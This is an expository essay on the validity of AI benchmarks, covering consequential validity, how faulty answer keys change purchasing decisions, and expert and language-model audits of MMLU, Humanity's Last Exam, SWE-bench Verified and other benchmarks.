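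The method depends on someone thinking of every claim that matters. Messick discusses an earlier example of Kane's, a test that assigns students to remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions behind it, but not the use of a single total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills hide weakness in others. The clinical benchmark in the last section had the same problem, since model A's high scores in other topics could hide its weakness in dosing.

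The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from AERA, APA and NCME, are closer to Messick than to his critics. They define validity in terms of interpretations of scores "for proposed uses", which Cizek thinks confuses his two questions. They also list consequences as one of five sources of validity evidence. *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, a slide from the board that oversees America's national school tests (NAGB), calls this source the most controversial of the five. It quotes the 1999 edition, in which a fundamental purpose of validation is to check whether a test brings its expected benefits. The 2014 edition follows Messick's rule that harmful effects count against validity when they result from construct under-representation or construct-irrelevant variance.

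No newer edition has replaced it. In June 2024, the three associations appointed a committee to revise the text, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). NCME's *President’s Message* (2026) reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early fall.

### Measuring the effect of faulty questions

Cook and Lineberry (2016), in *Consequences Validity Evidence*, suggest thinking of a test as an intervention whose benefits should outweigh its costs and side effects. They compare educational tests to mammograms, which also affect the people who take them. To judge an intervention, researchers ask what would have happened without it. Messick similarly recommends weighing a proposed use of a test against the alternatives.

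For a set of faulty questions, the natural alternative is the same benchmark with the faults corrected. This gives a definition of their effect:

effect = expected outcome when a decision uses the benchmark as it stands − expected outcome when it uses the corrected benchmark

If higher outcomes are better, a negative effect means the faulty questions do harm. The outcomes are expected values, averaged over what the decision-maker can't know in advance, such as which models will be available and how well they will work in practice.

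In the clinical benchmark, model A gets 50 percent of drug dosing questions right and 90 percent of the rest, while model B gets 84 percent throughout. Suppose that 12 of the 20 dosing questions have a misplaced decimal point in the key, that neither model gives the same wrong dose as the key, and that the other 88 questions are sound. A then scores 76 and B about 74, but with the keys corrected A would score 82 and B 84. B loses more points to the faulty keys because it gets more of the doses right. A hospital that buys the top scorer will buy A, but would have bought B if the keys had been correct.

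Whether this result is bad depends on what the hospital uses the model for. Suppose both models do as well at the hospital as they do on sound questions. If the hospital needs to check 1,000 drug doses, A gets 500 right and B would have got 840, so the faulty keys lead to 340 fewer correct answers. If it needs 1,000 diagnoses instead, A gets 900 right and B would have got 840, so the faulty keys lead the hospital to the better model and to 60 more correct answers.

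This example supports Cizek's separation of meaning from use, at least for single questions. The keys are equally wrong in both cases, even though the second hospital was lucky. But the example also supports Messick's point about values. A hospital that needs 1,000 dose checks and 1,000 diagnoses has to decide how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with a wrong dose. A is the better purchase only if a wrong diagnosis is nearly six times as bad as a wrong dose.

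The effect also depends on the rule that turns scores into decisions.

| Decision rule | Benchmark as it stands (A 76, B 74) | Corrected benchmark (A 82, B 84) | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the top scorer | A | B | Yes |
| Approve models that score at least 70 | Both | Both | No |
| Approve models that score at least 75 | A only | Both | Yes |
| Approve models that score at least 80 | Neither | Both | Yes |

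The faulty answer keys lower one model's score by six points and the other's by ten. Both models still pass if the pass mark is 70, but if it is 80, the faulty keys keep both products out of the hospital.

A study has to compare the original benchmark with a corrected version, not with one that leaves out the faulty questions. Deleting the 12 dosing questions would also put A ahead, so a study that used that version would wrongly conclude that the faults were harmless.

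### Why one question rarely has an effect of its own

If only some of the 12 keys were wrong, each wrong key would lower A's score by an average of 0.5 points and B's by 0.84. With five wrong keys, B would still lead by 79.8 to 79.5. With six, A would lead by 79.00 to 78.96. The sixth wrong key would therefore change which one is bought, even though it is no worse an error than the other five.

With all 12 keys wrong, correcting any one of them has no effect on which model the hospital buys, because the remaining 11 are more than enough to keep A in front. Adding up the effects of single questions can therefore give a badly wrong figure for the set, since the 12 keys together do determine the purchase. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the total effect among the questions. It averages each question's contribution over every possible order of correction. Here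 it would assign each key a twelfth of the effect, because the 12 are interchangeable.

A single question can still have an expected effect before anyone knows which models will compete. If the benchmark influences the outcome only through a decision, this effect is the probability that the question changes the decision, multiplied by the average difference in outcome when it does. The probability is usually small. One MMLU question accounts for about 0.007 percentage points of a model's score, so it can change a ranking only when two models are almost exactly tied.

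Calling a single question consequentially valid or invalid in general therefore makes little sense. A reviewer can tell that an answer key is wrong without knowing who will use the benchmark, but to tell whether the error does harm, the reviewer also needs to know how the benchmark will be used, the decision rule, the competing models and how sound the other questions are. It is more useful to estimate how a whole set of flagged questions affects a specific decision.

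### Teaching to the test

Teachers teach to the test when they spend class time on what an exam will cover at the expense of the rest of the subject. Salaudeen and colleagues see a similar risk in AI companies, which use benchmark scores to allocate resources and guide further training. If a benchmark doesn't measure the ability developers care about, training to raise the score may not improve the model. Stanford AIMS Lab relates the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

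This can happen with a good question. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of rewordings of the question about the first drug to give in a severe allergic reaction. The model then answers it correctly but may be no better at handling other emergencies. The question is still correct and relevant to clinical knowledge, but the model's score is now too high as a measure of that knowledge, a case of Messick's irrelevant easiness.

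Correcting the 12 dosing keys wouldn't help with this. The harm occurs with both versions of the benchmark, so it cancels out when we subtract one outcome from the other. The remedy is to write new questions the developer hasn't seen.

Sometimes the two problems combine. A developer who trains a model on the dosing questions and their faulty keys may teach it the wrong doses. Correcting the keys would prevent this, so the harm counts as an effect of the faulty questions. The calculation has to include how developers use the benchmark, as well as how buyers use the scores, to capture this harm.

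Preparing for a test can also be useful. Messick mentions that performance assessments, which ask students to carry out realistic tasks, were appealing partly for their promise of better teaching. When a test covers its subject well, preparing for it mostly means learning the subject. Developers are likely to neglect whatever a benchmark leaves out, which is another reason to protect its coverage when removing faulty questions.

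### How AI researchers use the term

Writers on AI evaluation usually use "consequential validity" to mean something broader than the effect of particular questions. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the real-world outcomes of decisions based on an assessment match its purpose. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. High scores might convince employers that a model can reason broadly, when it may only be good at structured multiple-choice problems, and those employers might replace workers with a system that can't do the job. They also discuss unfairness to particular groups, incentives to game a test, policies based on flawed assessments, and whether attention to olympiad problems could lead researchers to neglect other kinds of reasoning.

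Stanford AIMS Lab has a similar list. Benchmarks that are easy to improve on attract too much effort, even if they measure less important abilities, and companies use leaderboard positions to support marketing claims that go far beyond the scores. In another example, regulators adopt a safety benchmark, and developers learn to pass its particular items without removing the real dangers.

Both works list consequential validity alongside content and construct validity. The Stanford textbook credits the idea to Messick's 1995 article, although he argued there against treating it as a separate type of validity. The textbook agrees with him on the main point, however. It says that bad consequences don't automatically make a benchmark invalid, but are relevant evidence about whether it serves its purpose.

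Most of the harms on these lists could come from a benchmark with no faulty questions. An employer could read too much into a GPQA score even if every key were correct, and a regulator could rely too heavily on a flawless set of safety items. Correcting flagged questions would not fix these problems. In other cases, whether corrections help depends on the cause of the harm. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of high-risk models have more obligations. If wrong keys put a model in the wrong class, correcting them would fix the mistake, but it wouldn't help if the benchmark doesn't measure risk in the first place.

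The broad and narrow meanings also require different evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend audits of social impact, ethical stress tests and feedback from the people affected. These methods can show that a benchmark is doing harm, but they can't measure how much of the harm comes from its faulty questions. Truong and colleagues use the term in the narrower sense when they propose measuring how flagged questions affect downstream tasks, which requires comparing results with and without the faults.

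## What expert reviewers have found in AI benchmarks

Experts have audited several well-known AI benchmarks, and their results vary widely. One team estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors, while another could confirm only 27 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions as correct in their original form. Some of this difference comes from the benchmarks, but much of it comes from the reviewers' methods.

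### Choices in the design of a review

Review organisers first have to decide who counts as an expert. A question's writer knows its intended meaning and may read that meaning into unclear wording. An outside specialist is more likely to notice the wording, but may not know the study or convention that makes the answer correct.

Reviewers can work with or without the answer key. A reviewer who skims the tidy solution to GSM8K's carnival question could easily miss the one wrong amount. A reviewer who solves the problem first will notice that their total differs from the key's. Solving every question takes much longer, though, and it wouldn't reveal a grading fault like the one in the popsicle question.

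With more than one reviewer, the organisers need a rule for combining verdicts. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each notices a real fault 60 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a sound question 10 percent of the time. If one objection is enough to reject a question, the panel catches 94 percent of the faults but also rejects 27 percent of the sound questions. If two are needed, it catches 65 percent of the faults and rejects 3 percent of the sound questions. Discussion can reduce this trade-off, because a reviewer who has found a decisive fact can show it to the others. Some organisers send disagreements to a senior arbitrator instead.

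Reviewers can use a random sample of questions to estimate the share of faulty ones in the whole benchmark. They find more faults per hour by reading flagged questions, but can infer little from those about the rest. They may also look harder for faults in a question they know was flagged. A careful audit therefore mixes flagged and unflagged questions without telling the reviewers which are which.

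### Faults among statistically flagged questions

Reviewers for Truong and colleagues read only the 50 flagged questions from each benchmark. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the three medical sets, a native speaker reviewed ThaiExam, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed GSM8K and high-school math. One of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed that benchmark. The team relied on public sources such as Wikipedia for five mixed MMLU subjects and OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense science questions.

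Reviewers of the medical sets most often complained about missing information. Some questions refer to a photograph or chart that isn't there. Others describe a patient whose symptoms fit two diagnoses, such as diarrhea caused by antibiotics and a *Salmonella* infection. Several questions in MMLU's clinical knowledge section ask for the "second most common" item without specifying a place or time, although the ranking depends on both. Some answers in the keys are also wrong, including one that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise, when it rises. In MedQA, which draws on medical board exams, some answer options are so similar that experts would have to debate best practice to choose between them.

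The Thai reviewer found problems that a translation would have hidden. The Thai numerals for three (๓) and seven (๗) look alike, and the software that scanned the original exams sometimes confused them. One question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The correct answer is seven, but the option marked as correct now reads "three".

Another Thai question concerns a doctor who is rushing to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone is expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to keep running but take a route where nobody will see. The reviewer thought that running straight to the patient was the most moral choice, and attributed the keyed answer to the exam's emphasis on outward conformity. That answer might be defensible in a test of Thai social norms, but the exam uses the question to test logical reasoning, and as a reasoning question it has no single correct answer.

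AIR-Bench contains harmful requests rewritten in imitation dialects, and some no longer test what they were meant to. One prompt, meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype, calls for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote stories about actual birds and got better safety scores as a result. The grading also has gaps, since any answer to a question about how a restaurant in Mumbai could keep digital accounts passed if it mentioned consulting a professional.

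Some answer keys in the five mixed MMLU subjects were the opposite of the truth. In one, a "parsimonious" statistical model was defined as having too many variables. Another question asked which option is not a classic property of computer security, and the keyed answer was "availability". The three classic properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the answer should have been "correctness".

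Some of the verdicts are debatable. An abstract algebra question defines an operation, written with an asterisk, and asks for the inverse of *a*. The right answer is −2 − *a*. The key is "(2+a)*-1", which equals −2 − *a* if the asterisk means ordinary multiplication, but not if it means the operation defined in the question. Truong and colleagues list this as a wrong key with no correct option available, but "ambiguous notation" would be more accurate. The question is faulty either way, so the total number of faulty questions doesn't change, but the counts of particular kinds of fault are less certain than that total.

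A larger weakness of the study is that the reviewers saw only flagged questions. The 84 percent figure for the best case shows that the flags led to many real faults, but we don't know how many objections the same reviewers would have raised to unflagged questions.

### A random sample of MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700. The team calls the checked set MMLU-Redux.

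For each question, the reviewers first checked whether it was clear, then whether its answer options were. If both were, they worked out how many of the options were correct. A question failed if it had no correct option or more than one. If it had exactly one, they compared that option with the answer key. They also looked for each question's original source and, when they could find it, used it to confirm errors.

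More than 9 percent of the sampled MMLU questions had errors. However, the sample gives every subject the same weight, while MMLU has many more questions in some subjects than in others. After adjusting for this, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU's 14,000 questions, or roughly 900, are faulty.

The errors are heavily concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about a third of the 100 had a wrong answer key. More than 20 percent of the questions were faulty in logical fallacies and in college chemistry. The benchmark-wide average of 6.49 percent is therefore a poor guide to any one subject, and it greatly understates the problem for a developer who uses only the virology questions.

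Many errors arose when the benchmark's developers copied questions from other sources. In college chemistry, the software sometimes treated the second line of a question as option A, which pushed the other options down and dropped the last one. Truong and colleagues independently found the same fault in a question about nuclear magnetic resonance, where a line of explanatory text is listed as the first option and the correct answer has moved from second to third. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears only in the textbook the question came from.

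Other faults came from missing context. The professional law questions assume American law without saying so. Almost all the "global facts" questions required outside sources, which sometimes conflicted. For example, one source supported the answer key on how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, and another contradicted it. An expert can flag such a question as unsafe to use but can't say which answer is right.

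### Why audits of Humanity's Last Exam disagree

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. According to the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, who describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, and a question could go forward only if leading AI models failed it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the remaining questions. Each question got one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers and reviewers approved the final selection in a second round.

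The reviewers checked whether questions followed the guidelines, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify the full solution. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human reviewers and AI analysis, it concluded that about 29 percent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

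The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI got lower figures from their own audits. They hired students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. Organisers, auditors and question writers then discussed each apparent error until they agreed. After a first round of corrections, a second sample gave an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4 percent, though chance could shift the result by about five points in either direction in a sample that size. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of 18 percent. The figure for these subjects rose to 25 percent when the organisers counted a question as disputed after a single expert objected.

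In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. The audit came from researchers at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested on HLE.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE organisers, general | Sample of 200 | Disagreement after discussion | 15.4% |
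| HLE organisers, by subject | Biology, chemistry, health | Disagreement among several experts | 18% |
| HLE organisers, stricter count | Same | One expert's objection | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry | Conflict with published literature | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | No confirmation that it was sound as released | 73% |

The first four figures differ less than they appear to. The 18 and 25 percent figures differ only in the rule for combining verdicts, and the stricter rule puts the organisers' figure within a few points of FutureHouse's. The 15.4 percent figure covers all subjects, and 41 percent of the exam is mathematics, where experts can often settle a dispute by calculation.

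The 73 percent figure reflects a different standard, because Zhai and colleagues passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts weighed all the evidence. The team generally left questions in the uncertain group in subjects such as the humanities, where it could not establish correctness reliably.

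The 1,143 revised questions also include some that needed corrections only to the written solution. These errors do not affect scores, because graders compare a model's response only with the final answer. About half of the 1,832 questions that did not pass had valid final answers. Adding the 668 that passed gives roughly 1,600 valid answers, or a little under two-thirds of the exam. The other answers were wrong or the team could not verify them.

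Zhai and colleagues also report that 38 percent of the biology and medicine questions that didn't pass had wrong answers. The rate for all questions in those subjects must be lower, since the ones that passed had correct answers. It could easily lie between the organisers' 18 percent and FutureHouse's 29 percent.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI object that outside reviewers can mistake a sound question for a faulty one. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may find nothing to support the answers. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options given, but reviewers looked for proof that the answer was right in general.

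A computer science question that Zhai and colleagues revised shows why this objection has some merit. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks how often the target accepts the draft's proposals when the two are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 1, as the theory predicts. An engineer who has run such a system could reasonably prefer the original answer. The question is ambiguous, and replacing one answer with the other doesn't fix that.

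The objection is weaker for answers that rest on unpublished experiments. The contributor may be right, but nobody else can check, and the exam's guidelines call for answers that experts in the field accept. Leaving those questions in the "uncertain" group seems fairer than calling them right or wrong.

### Faults that three engineers missed

SWE-bench Verified came out of an earlier expert review. Its problems are real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and models can't see the tests their fixes have to pass. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers working independently on each. They removed problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests, leaving 500.

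OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems.

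Of the 82 faulty problems, 49 had tests that required details a correct fix doesn't need. In one, the program has to read a certain kind of label in Python code, but the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem's description. A model can solve the problem correctly and still fail because it chose another name. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description didn't mention. The original fix for one of these dealt with three separate bugs, and its tests check all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

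OpenAI has a stake in this result because unfair tests lower its own models' scores. But the code is public, so anyone can confirm that the tests require a function that does not appear in the report.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the three original engineers missed these faults. One likely reason is that an overly narrow test is hard to recognise without seeing a correct solution fail it. A reviewer who has seen only the official fix, which passes, has to imagine other solutions. By 2026, models had produced many other solutions, and their failures showed which problems were worth rereading.

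The 82 faulty problems make up 16 percent of the 500, and the true total is probably higher because the engineers did not audit the other 362. This method of choosing problems would tend to miss tests that accept bad fixes, because such tests would rarely cause a model to fail. A faulty problem can also look sound when models pass it only because they have seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, a later model, had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software.

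OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-Bench Pro, whose own audit comes up in the next section.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

Developers who want a difficult benchmark often keep only the questions that current models fail. A model may fail because the question is too hard or because the answer key is wrong, and this filter keeps both kinds of question.

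Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions and 5 percent have wrong keys. Models fail 99 percent of those, since they rarely happen to give the same wrong answer as the key, and they fail 20 percent of the sound questions. The filter then keeps 495 of the 500 questions with wrong keys, but only 1,900 of the 9,500 sound ones. Wrong keys now make up 495 of 2,395 questions, or 21 percent, four times their original share. In general,

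share of kept questions with wrong keys = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

where w is the share of submitted questions with wrong keys, a is the models' failure rate on them, and b is their failure rate on sound questions. The result depends heavily on b, so the problem gets worse as models improve.

| Models' failure rate on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share with wrong keys |
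|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 495 | 9% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 495 | 21% |
| 5% | 475 | 495 | 51% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |

Reviewers can remove some of the wrong answer keys. If 20 percent of the keys are wrong, reviewers would have to remove about 80 percent of those to bring the share back down to 5 percent, which is a lot to expect if they aren't checking the full solution.

HLE used this kind of filter. Its organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 5 percent of the attempts had wrong answer keys and the models failed 99 percent of those, about 27 percent of the questions that reached human reviewers would have had wrong keys. The 5 percent is an assumption, but at that rate carelessness among contributors would be enough to explain the error rates that auditors later found, without any cheating.

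The prize money may have made things worse by rewarding questions designed to trip models up. FutureHouse objected to one that asks which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas.

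*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether the questions that models fail are more likely to be faulty. The team worked with 22 research groups to build a bioengineering benchmark of 380 multiple-choice questions. The questions had already gone through expert review in the groups that wrote them and a central quality check. After testing 21 models, the team took the 20 questions with the fewest correct answers and 20 that every model got right, shuffled them together, and sent them to experts from 17 groups without saying which were which.

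The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the 20 hardest questions, compared with 5 of the 20 easiest. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 times. In their comments, the experts attributed many of the failures to ambiguous phrasing, vague superlatives such as "most effectively", or more than one defensible answer. Very few of the hardest questions were hard only because they required deep knowledge.

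The experts wanted changes to a quarter of the easy questions, even though all 21 models agreed with the key on each of them, which makes wrong keys unlikely. This suggests that reviewers who can ask for a revision will often do so. Counting every requested change as a fault therefore gives a higher rate than counting only wrong keys. The result also gives a rough idea of what a comparison group, which Truong and colleagues lacked, might have shown. Even if reviewers would have objected to a quarter of ordinary questions, 84 percent is far above that.

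Ye and colleagues removed the 21 questions that needed changes and kept the other 359. But 340 of those were never audited, including some that most models failed. Auditing only the two extremes can show that model failure is a warning sign of a faulty question, but it can miss faults in the questions in between.

### How far experts agree

Reviewers agree more about which questions are faulty in some subjects than in others. Gema and colleagues compared three reviewers' judgments in five subjects with many errors. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was a perfect 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but 0.71 for logical fallacies, 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. Reviewers can use a proof to settle whether two logical formulas are equivalent, but not which description of a pandemic is best.

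In the BioEVAL audit, experts cast 231 votes. On the easy questions, 78 percent of votes were to leave the question unchanged, compared with only 36 percent on the hardest questions. Most questions had about five votes, but some had as few as two, and on those a different pair of experts could easily have reached a different verdict.

The questions in *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are about how a fictional character would respond to a situation, given the character's personality and memories. To test the benchmark's answers, three researchers with experience in personality assessment chose between candidate answers written by language models, without seeing the answer key. A senior professor settled disagreements. All three researchers picked the same candidate and found it acceptable without changes in only about a third of cases.

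A separate team then checked 176 of the 673 finished questions, spread evenly across characters and stages of life. Three experts chose from the four options without seeing the answer key. All three picked the keyed answer on 157 questions (89 percent), and two of the three picked it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept the keyed answer for each. If the three had guessed at random, they would all have picked the keyed answer on less than 2 percent of questions.

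The two teams did different tasks, so the jump from one-third to 89 percent doesn't mean the second team was better. The first team compared three answers written for the same character, all of which might be reasonable, and had to agree that one needed no editing. The second team compared answers written for four different characters, after a language model had removed any that were too similar to the key. The blind check is good evidence that experts can tell the characters apart, but it doesn't show that the keyed answer is the best response the character could give, which the first team often disagreed about.

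The blind check is worth copying. If two of the three experts had consistently chosen an option other than the key, Peng and colleagues would have known that something was wrong, even if no one had noticed a fault while reading. A blind check of the computer security question would almost certainly have shown that its key was wrong.

### Expert review as a gold standard

Reviewers have repeatedly found faults that earlier experts missed. But researchers often treat experts' labels as correct when they test other methods, as Truong and colleagues did with the GSM8K labels.

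| Benchmark | Earlier expert review | What a later review found |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Labels for 88 faulty questions out of 997 | 16 more faulty questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | Three engineers per problem | About 82 faulty problems among 138 hard ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One to three reviews, then a second round | 15.4% disputed, after further corrections |
| BioEVAL | Review by the authors' groups and a central check | 21 of 40 selected questions needed changes |

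Truong and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume a benchmark is sound just because experts wrote it, and have to infer its quality from how test takers behave. The first claim is right, but the second goes too far, because another group of experts confirmed the faults in all four cases.

The earlier reviews also had weaknesses that better design could fix. HLE's reviewers were not required to check the solutions, and BioEVAL's first reviewers belonged to the groups that wrote the questions. SWE-bench Verified is the most worrying case because three engineers reviewed each problem independently, which is already more than most benchmarks can afford. Extra reviewers help less if they all study the same official solution and overlook the same alternatives, because their mistakes are then not independent. Showing reviewers correct answers that failed the tests would probably help more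 than adding a fourth or fifth reviewer.

The weight an expert's verdict deserves depends on the evidence for it. Anyone can redo a calculation, and reviewers' votes don't change the result, but in much of medicine and the social sciences, a "faulty" label means that most of the experts asked considered the question faulty. Audits in those fields should publish how the votes split, so that users can decide whether to drop a question that one in three experts objected to.

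Expert review is also the only one of these methods that could find irrelevant questions, but few of the audits looked for them. The five categories in MMLU-Redux and the 19 in HLE-Verified all concern clarity and correctness. Truong and colleagues noted a "construct issue" in a few questions. One, in the US foreign policy section, asks what "American multiplication table" means. The answer is population growth, but the phrase is not a standard term in the field, and only readers of the question's source textbook would be likely to know it. The team had no category for irrelevance, so they recorded the question as ambiguous. A question like the one about penicillin would have passed most of these audits, so their error rates are almost no evidence of whether the questions are relevant.

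## How well language models review benchmark questions

Few large benchmarks get a full expert review because it costs so much, but a language model can read every question for far less. Since 2025, researchers have used models to review math problems, medical calculations, Arabic exams and software tasks. When people recheck the questions the models flag, they often confirm the faults. Fewer studies have checked the questions the models passed, and several of those found many faults the models had missed.

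### How a model reviews a question

In the simplest design, one model reads a question, its answer key and some graded responses, and gives a verdict. Truong and colleagues wrote such a prompt for GSM8K, which has the model solve the problem and compare its result with the key. If the two match, the model looks for ambiguous wording, and then checks whether the grader rejected any correct responses. The model then reports one category of fault and a reason of at most 15 words.

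One example in the prompt shows why the model has to do the calculation itself. Johnny's father loses $5 on a horse race, wins $11 on the next and then loses one and a half times what he won. His average loss is $3.50 per race, but the answer key gives $3 because its author multiplied 10 instead of 11 by 1.5. The mistake is as easy to miss as the one in the carnival question.

A model that can see the answer key while reviewing a question may end up justifying the key. A stricter design has the model answer before seeing the key, as the experts did in HEART-Bench's blind check. If the model's answer differs from the key, either the key or the model is wrong, and someone still has to find out which.

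Other teams ask several models and combine their verdicts. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, removed a question from its Arabic benchmarks only if three LLM judges all called it flawed. A team that wants to miss as few faults as possible can instead follow up every fault that any model reports.

For software tasks, reading the task and its tests is often not enough to judge them, because an unfair test can look reasonable until a correct solution fails it. An agent, which is a model that can use tools and work through many steps, can open the project's code, run the tests and study failed attempts. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives its agents the rule of thumb that a task is at fault if most of five competent developers, given the instructions but not the tests, would write solutions that the tests reject.

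The last design compares embeddings instead of asking a model for a verdict. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can therefore measure how close a question is to a construct by comparing its embedding with those of other questions about that construct.

### What KLEAR asks its reviewer

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed set of criteria for reviewing questions. GPT-5.5 first turned Korean exam questions into harder ones that need the same knowledge but more skill in applying it. It then reviewed each new question against eleven criteria, marking each criterion pass, fail or uncertain. The reviewer saw the proposed answer but not the reasoning behind it, and had to solve the question before judging it. A single "uncertain" sent the question back for revision.

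| What the reviewer checks | Questions that did not pass at first |
|---|---|
| The keyed answer is correct | 1.2% |
| Only one option is correct | 1.9% |
| The wording has one reading and gives all the information needed | 1.1% |
| The question needs no knowledge beyond a fixed list of facts | 2.2% |
| The text has no formatting or spelling errors | 0.5% |
| The question demands the intended kind of application | 18.5% |
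| It still needs the same level of knowledge as the original | 14.5% |
| No shortcut leads to the answer | 33.5% |
| The question doesn't give away the facts it tests | 27.5% |
| Each wrong option reflects one identifiable mistake | 17.3% |
| Matching an option to a stated fact doesn't give the answer | 6.6% |

The rubric covers much more than the clarity and correctness checks in most audits. Several criteria concern what Messick called irrelevant easiness, where a test taker can get the right answer without the intended skill. The reviewer raised objections under these criteria most often and rarely objected to an answer key. But the reviewer, GPT-5.5, had also written the questions, and a misconception that leads a model to write a wrong key could also lead it to approve that key.

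After one round of revision, 623 of the 1,964 questions passed every criterion and were hard enough that a weaker model got them wrong. Human annotators checked 301 of these and found defects in 49 (16 percent), most often awkward Korean. The only criterion that both the model and the annotators applied was whether a question demanded the intended kind of application. The model had passed all 301 questions on this criterion, but the annotators rejected 4.3 percent.

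The true share of defects could be higher. The annotators judged whether the listed facts supported the keyed answer, so both they and the model could have missed a false statement in the list. They also saw none of the 1,341 questions that failed the automated stage, so the study could not measure how many sound questions the reviewer rejected.

### Judging relevance and coverage

The most direct test of relevance is a 2026 preprint, *Are LLMs better expert judges?*, which compares eleven language models with psychology students and academics. Each model rated the items many times, and the researchers treated its ratings as one panel. They also planted control items unrelated to the construct. Several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, rated items almost identically each time and spotted the irrelevant ones more accurately than the human panels.

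The agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because a model that repeats the same mistake also agrees with itself. The control items are better evidence, but they were conceptually far from the construct. The irrelevant questions that slip into benchmarks are usually closer to it, such as "Who discovered penicillin?" in a test of clinical knowledge. The preprint recommends using models' ratings alongside those of human experts for now.

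*Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) tested embeddings on two personality questionnaires that each measure five traits, such as extraversion. It assigned each item to the trait whose other items had the most similar embeddings on average. Ten psychology graduate students did the same task by rating how essential each item was to each trait.

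| | Graduate students | Five embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Questionnaire, which describes behaviour | 82% | 64% to 80% |
| Big Five Inventory, which uses short trait descriptions | 72% | 75% to 97.5% |

The students did better than the models on descriptions of behaviour but worse on short descriptions. The best model on the second questionnaire was trained on correlations between people's answers to personality items, which is close to the task, but it scored only 72 percent on the first questionnaire.

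This method can place an item among existing categories, but those categories come from the test's own developers. If every item for a trait were off-topic, the items would still resemble each other, so the method would not detect the problem. Embeddings also measure shared subject matter. The penicillin question mentions a drug, so its embedding would probably be close to those of questions about treatment. Correcting the carnival question's key from 2,280 to 2,180 would hardly change its embedding, so the method is not useful for finding wrong answers.

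Models can also help check a benchmark's coverage by sorting its questions into the categories of a blueprint. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks by the kind of thinking they require, and it classified 61 percent as pure recall. A reviewer who approved questions one at a time would likely miss this imbalance.

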